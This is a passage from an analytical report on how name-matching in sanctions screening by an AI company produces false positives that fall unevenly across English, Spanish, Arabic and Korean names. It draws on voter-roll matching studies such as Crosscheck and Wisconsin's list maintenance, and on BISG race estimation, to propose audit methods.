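| Jose Garcia | 320 | 352 | Yes | Published surname count, assumed given name |
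| Mohammed Hassan | 200 | 1,000 | Yes | Assumed |
| Ahmed Ali | 100 | 500 | No | Assumed |
| Kim Min Jun | 215 | 430 | Yes | Census surname share, assumed given name |
| Chung Ji Hoon | 43 | 86 | Yes | Census surname share, assumed given name |

For the English names, the rate for James Smith is the estimated 30,000 Americans with that name divided by the roughly 232 million white and Black Americans. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020), a study of double voting in the United States, found nearly 900,000 voters named Patricia, or a little under 1%. Smiths make up about 1% of white and Black Americans, and multiplying the two shares gives about 80 Patricia Smiths per million.

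The Spanish figures are based on counts of 25,000 Maria Garcias and a million Garcias among 62 million Hispanic Americans, and on an assumption that 2% of the Garcias are named Jose. The Korean figures are based on the census shares for Kim and Chung, and on an assumption that one person in 1,000 has each given name. The Arabic figures are guesses, because no good name counts exist for Arabic-speaking countries.

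The loose rule accepts Smyth for Smith and José García with its accents. It also accepts Muhammad, Mohamed, Hasan, Ahmad and Aly for the Arabic names, and Min Joon, Jung and Jeong for the Korean ones. The example assumes these variants add a tenth to the English and Spanish totals, double the Korean ones and multiply the Arabic ones by five. It also assumes that nobody has a listed name from another culture, and that one namesake in 60 shares a listed person's birth year.

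| Rule | Group | False positives per million | Share of all flags | Disparity ratio to English names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | English | 210 | 38% | 1 |
| Exact name | Spanish | 720 | 44% | 3.4 |
| Exact name | Arabic | 300 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Exact name | Korean | 258 | 4% | 1.2 |
| Variants accepted | English | 231 | 25% | 1 |
| Variants accepted | Spanish | 792 | 29% | 3.4 |
| Variants accepted | Arabic | 1,500 | 41% | 6.5 |
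| Variants accepted | Korean | 516 | 5% | 2.2 |
| Exact name and birth year | English | 3.5 | 10% | 1 |
| Exact name and birth year | Spanish | 12 | 12% | 3.4 |
| Exact name and birth year | Arabic | 103 | 77% | 30 |
| Exact name and birth year | Korean | 4.3 | 1% | 1.2 |

Exact matching flags about 32,800 innocent people, and accepting spelling variants raises this to 54,800. Nearly all of the increase comes from Arabic names, because most men named Mohammed Hassan spell the name differently from the list and so aren't flagged under exact matching. Real lists often include several spellings as aliases, so exact matching against them would flag more of these men.

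Adding a birth year to exact matching cuts the total to about 2,000 and greatly reduces the burden on every group. But the ratio between Arabic and English names rises from 1.4 to 30, entirely because one entry on the list, Ahmed Ali's, has no birth year, so the check can't clear any of his 1,500 exact namesakes. If his entry had one, the ratio would stay at 1.4. If Maria Garcia's entry were the one without a birth year, Spanish names would have the highest rate, about 116 times the English one.

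Korean names never account for more than 5% of the flags in the table because the group is small, but when the check accepts variants, Koreans have more than twice the false positive rate of people with English names.

These illustrative numbers don't estimate any real company's errors. A real list has tens of thousands of names, and a real fuzzy matcher would also flag people with different but similar names, such as Mohammed Hussein. The results depend most on the assumed figures for Arabic names. If Mohammed Hassan and Ahmed Ali were half as common as assumed, the Arabic rate with variants accepted would fall to 750 per million, slightly below the Spanish rate.

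### Changing the list

The same calculation shows how much the burden on each population depends on whom governments list. In the next table, the watchlist still has 12 people, but six come from one culture and two from each of the others. The company accepts name variants, and each entry has the average number of namesakes that entries from its culture had before.

| Culture with half the entries | English rate per million | Spanish | Arabic | Korean | Largest share of flags |
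|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 462 | 528 | 1,000 | 344 | English, 50% |
| Spanish | 154 | 1,584 | 1,000 | 344 | Spanish, 55% |
| Arabic | 154 | 528 | 3,000 | 344 | Arabic, 68% |
| Korean | 154 | 528 | 1,000 | 1,032 | Arabic, 38% |

When half the entries are English names, people with English names receive half of all flags, but people with Arabic names are still flagged at more than twice their rate. When half the entries are Korean names, people with Korean names are flagged at the highest rate, by a small margin, but receive only 13% of all flags.

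The third row is the closest to the UN list. About half the names on that list were Muslim in early 2023, according to *The Mohammad Bias*. The names on the six main lists combined were mostly Slavic at the time. Adding Slavic names to the example would change none of its rates, because no group in it has Slavic names. An audit can therefore miss the most affected users if it leaves their group out of the comparison.

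### From flags to hours

The burden of each flag can widen or narrow the gap between populations. Suppose clearing a flag takes an hour and losing the account is as bad as losing 20 hours. People with English names are flagged 1.2 times on average, and 10% of them stay blocked, so their average burden is 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 hours. People with Arabic names are flagged three times on average, perhaps because the service rechecks users whenever the list changes, and 20% of them stay blocked, so their average burden is 3 + 4 = 7 hours.

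With variants accepted, the total burden is about 44,000 hours for the 13,860 flagged people with English names and 157,500 hours for the 22,500 with Arabic names. Averaged over everyone in each group, the burden per person is about 14 times as high for people with Arabic names, although their false positive rate is only 6.5 times as high. All the hour figures are invented, and a company would have to replace them with figures from its own support records.

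Voting records show that a group can be flagged less often but face worse consequences when it is. Morris (2020), in *Who Votes After Their Registration is Cancelled?*, studied people whom North Carolina removed from its voter rolls between 2010 and 2016. Minority voters were less likely than white voters to be removed. But after removal, they were more likely to have to cast a provisional ballot, which officials count only after checking the voter's eligibility, even though their eligibility had not changed. Officials were also less likely to count those ballots. Comparing removal rates alone would therefore have suggested that white voters were worse off.

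### Auditing a real system

An auditor can replace the invented inputs by running a public sanctions list against a file of real names:

1. Take the list with its aliases, birth dates and countries.
2. Find a file of full names that records each person's group and, ideally, birth date.
3. Run every distinct name through the company's matcher, using the company's threshold and several on either side of it.
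4. Apply the rule for birth dates and remove anyone who really is on the list.
5. Weight each remaining match by the number of people with that name in each group.

The range of thresholds matters because a small change in threshold can alter the result. In one test by Shahbazi and colleagues, which matched songs rather than people, the program Ditto treated every musical genre fairly at a threshold of 0.60 but treated seven unfairly at 0.65.

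US voter files are a good source of names because they contain full names and birth dates, and several Southern states also record voters' self-reported race. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses the files of six such states to tabulate names by race, including about 338,000 surnames. The tables list each part of a name separately, so an auditor who wants full names needs the voter files themselves.

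Small groups are hard to measure even in files this large. Florida has 13 million registered voters, of whom 2% are Asian, so a false positive rate of 500 per million would produce about 130 flags among Asian voters. In Alabama, where 0.6% of 3.1 million voters are Asian, the same rate would produce about 9 flags, and chance alone could easily make the count 5 or 15. Voter files also leave out non-citizens and children. OpenAI screens users in 225 countries and territories, so an audit based on American voters would cover only some of the people it screens.

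Someone without access to the matcher can send test names through the sign-up page. If the names were random, it would take about 480,000 fake accounts to get 100 flags at the example's rate of 210 per million. But the same name and birth date should get the same answer every time, so a tester needs to try each distinct name only once and can weight the results by how common the names are. It makes sense to start with common names and names similar to listed ones.

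Matched pairs test only whether the matcher treats two kinds of names differently. For a listed Catherine Johnson and a listed Mohammed Hassan, the tester would invent one stranger each. The strangers' names would be similar in length and rarity, and each stranger would differ from the listed person by the same number of letters and the same gap in birth year. If the system flags the second stranger much more often over hundreds of such pairs, the matcher probably does treat the two kinds of names differently. The test doesn't measure the burden, because matching the names on rarity removes the effect of name concentration.

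The company, or an auditor with its permission, should run any test that uses thousands of fake accounts. Otherwise, the system might block the accounts because they look like abuse, which would spoil the results.

### When nobody has recorded ethnicity

Most companies don't know their users' ethnicity. The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people with a surname and that of the person's neighbourhood. The US consumer finance regulator adopted it to look for discrimination in lending. For each race:

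score = share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of the neighbourhood of that race / share of the country of that race

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns it into a probability. Dividing by the national share prevents double counting, because the surname and neighbourhood figures both reflect how common each race is.

Suppose half of Americans named Lee are Asian and half are white, and a user named Lee lives in an area that is 20% Asian and 80% white. The country is 5.9% Asian and 57.8% white. The Asian score is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.059 = 1.69 and the white score is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.578 = 0.69, so the user has a 1.69 / (1.69 + 0.69) = 71% chance of being Asian. To estimate each group's false positive rate, the auditor adds up the probabilities of belonging to that group for everyone flagged and divides by their sum for everyone checked. Assigning each person to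 their most likely race discards the uncertainty and can badly distort the comparison.

The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Dasanaike and Imai point out that this assumption may fail for Asian Americans, because Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese families have different surnames and often live in different areas.

BISG works worst for people whose surnames are too rare for the census tables. Standard BISG then uses the national racial make-up in place of the surname's. That figure cancels out of the formula, so the estimate depends only on the neighbourhood. If the user in the example had a rare Asian surname instead of Lee, the estimated chance of being Asian would fall from 71% to 20%. Asian and Hispanic voters are the most likely to have surnames missing from the tables, and for those voters Dasanaike and Imai found that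 standard BISG was barely better than guessing from each group's overall share.

Dasanaike and Imai estimate the missing figures from similar names. A language model turns each name into 1,024 numbers, so that names with similar spelling or origins get similar numbers, and a second model is trained to predict race from them. The best version used full names and was trained on two million voters in four Southern states. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG's estimates of the Hispanic share of a neighbourhood were off by 12.2 percentage points on average, and the full-name version's by 3.0. Dasanaike and Imai expect the full-name version to be less accurate outside the South.

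Full names are especially important in audits of name checks, because the flag also depends on the name. Suppose the system wrongly flags 100 people who share the listed name Min-jun Lee and live in areas like the one above. An auditor who used only their surname and neighbourhood would count 29 of them as white, though hardly any white Americans are named Min-jun, and the estimated gap would be much smaller than the real one.

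Such refinements don't help with a group that the categories omit. Dasanaike and Imai sort people into white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, American Indian and other. The census has traditionally counted Arab Americans as white, so an audit could find similar error rates for white and Asian users even if the system flagged people named Mohammed Hassan many times as often as people named James Smith. To detect this, the auditor should group users by the origin of their names. This method is also easier to defend, because the filter acts on the name and the auditor doesn't have to guess anyone's race.

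### Matching voters across states

Election officials have matched names on a far larger scale than any published test of sanctions screening, and researchers have checked some of the results. Kansas started the best-known program, Interstate Crosscheck, in December 2005 to find people registered in more than one state by comparing first names, last names and dates of birth. In 2012 it compared more than 45 million records and flagged over a million.

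Goel and colleagues obtained the lists Crosscheck had sent to Iowa. For some pairs on the lists, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Two different people with the same name and birth date would share those digits only once in 10,000 cases, so comparing the digits is a fairly reliable way to check whether a match is correct.

| Iowa's list | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
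| Pairs flagged | 100,140 | 139,333 |
| Pairs with digits from both states | 34,900 | 48,955 |
| Share of those that were different people | 25.5% | 30.2% |
| Same person, both registrations used to vote | 7 | 9 |
| Same person, only the older registration used | 2,542 | 2,018 |

More than a quarter of the matches with known digits were false, even though the full names and full birth dates agreed. About 65% of all pairs lacked the digits from at least one state, so officials usually had no further identifier to check. Indiana told its officials to cancel the older of two matching registrations. Based on the 2012 figures, this would have cancelled more than 300 registrations used to cast legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

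Crosscheck produced so many coincidental matches because it compared two very large lists. If n people have the same name and birth year, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and about one pair in 365 shares a birthday. A hundred such people produce about 14 coincidental matches, and a thousand produce about 1,370. A name shared by ten times as many people therefore produces about a hundred times as many false matches.

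Goel and colleagues used a more exact version of this calculation to study the 2012 election nationwide. They accounted for the link between names and birthdays; many women named June, for example, were born in June. Of 763,133 pairs of votes with the same name and birth date, they estimated that 97% came from two different people. Most of the rest may have been clerical errors. The 97% share is much higher than the share in the Iowa table because this count includes only pairs in which both registrations were used to vote. Many people leave an old registration behind when they move, but they hardly ever vote twice.

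A sanctions check is much less prone to such coincidences because its list is short. An innocent Jose Garcia has about one chance in 21,900 of sharing the full birth date of a single listed Jose Garcia. But if 20,000 Americans have that name, he has about a 60% chance of sharing his birth date with at least one of the others. An AI company that compared new users with millions of people it had already banned would also be prone to these chance matches, so it would need a stronger identifier than a name and a birth date, especially for people with common names.

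Some birth dates in the voter files were also unreliable. About 14% of the vote records had a birthday on the first of a month, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Some election offices enter such dates when the real one is missing, and the researchers left these records out of their main estimate.

### Crosscheck's effect on minority voters

The figures by ethnicity come from journalists. Rolling Stone's *The GOP’s Stealth War Against Voters* reported that one in six Hispanic people, one in seven Asian Americans and one in nine African Americans in Crosscheck states were on the list. An analyst named Swedlund told the magazine that "the outcome is discriminatory against minorities". An earlier Al Jazeera investigation, based on lists from Georgia, Virginia and Washington, put the figures at one in seven for African Americans and one in eight for Asian Americans, according to Latin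 Post's *Republican Crosscheck Program Threatens to Remove Voting Privileges for Millions of Minorities* (2014).

Black and Asian voters rank in opposite orders in the two sets of figures, perhaps because the sets cover different states or years. Neither set includes the rate for white voters, which is needed to calculate a disparity ratio. More importantly, a listing could be correct. In Iowa, 70–75% of the pairs with known digits were the same person registered twice, so a group whose members often move between states would appear on the list more often even if no two people shared a name. Goel and colleagues did not break down the false matches by ethnicity.

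False matches still probably fell more heavily on Hispanic and Asian voters, because the number of coincidences rises steeply with the number of people who share a name. Someone with access to the Iowa data could test this by applying BISG to the pairs whose digits differed. Kansas suspended Crosscheck indefinitely in December 2019 to settle a lawsuit, according to *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023).

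A rule can also harm people by failing to match them. Georgia's "exact match" law put a voter's registration on hold if the name differed from the one in driver or Social Security records, even if only because of a typing error. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of record matching, cites research showing that such a rule could affect mainly non-white voters. The burden formula still works if "match" is set to 1 when a person's name fails to match their own record. An AI company that compares account names with passport names should check for this error, since people with transliterated names may use more than one spelling.

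### Wrong flags in Wisconsin

The best audit of wrongful flags by race covers people Wisconsin suspected of having moved. In 2017 a consortium of states compared Wisconsin's voter roll with driver records, postal records and other states' voter records, and flagged 341,855 people. The state sent each a postcard and initially removed everyone who didn't confirm their address. After some of those removed turned up to vote, the state printed special poll books with their names.

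Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, collected these books from a random sample of precincts and looked for people who had voted from their supposedly outdated address, which meant they had been wrongly flagged. They estimated each voter's race as a probability because Wisconsin's records didn't include it.

| Group | Share of flagged people who voted from the old address |
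|---|---|
| White | 2.8% |
| Black | 8.1% |
| Hispanic | 5.5% |
| Asian | 2.6% |

Among all flagged minority voters, the share known to be wrongly flagged was 6.5%, more than twice the white share. The true shares could be higher, because people who hadn't moved but didn't vote aren't counted. These aren't false positive rates, which would require knowing how many people of each race the state had checked. Differences in turnout don't explain the gap, because among flagged people who voted, more than 21% of Black voters and about 10% of white voters used their old address.

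Shared names probably weren't the main cause. The error rate was no higher for Asian voters than for white voters, and living with someone of the same surname did not raise the risk. Huber and colleagues suspect that frequent moves made it harder to tell which of a person's addresses was current. The size of the racial gap is therefore weak evidence about name checks, but an AI company could adapt the method by sampling its flagged users and using later identity checks to establish who they are.

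The study also shows how many people fail to correct an error, which is rarely measured. Only 6,153 people returned the postcard to confirm their address. The state later restored 12,133 others who had apparently been flagged by mistake, and the researchers estimated that another 9,000 voted from their old address. So at least 77% of the people known to have been wrongly flagged did not reply. Some of them never received the card or took it for junk mail.

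If 77% of wrongly flagged users in the example stayed blocked, regardless of their names, the average burden would rise to 16.6 hours for people with English names and 18.4 hours for people with Arabic names. The combined burden on the two groups would more than triple, from about 202,000 hours to 644,000, with the same number of flags. Nearly all of it would come from lost accounts rather than time spent on appeals.
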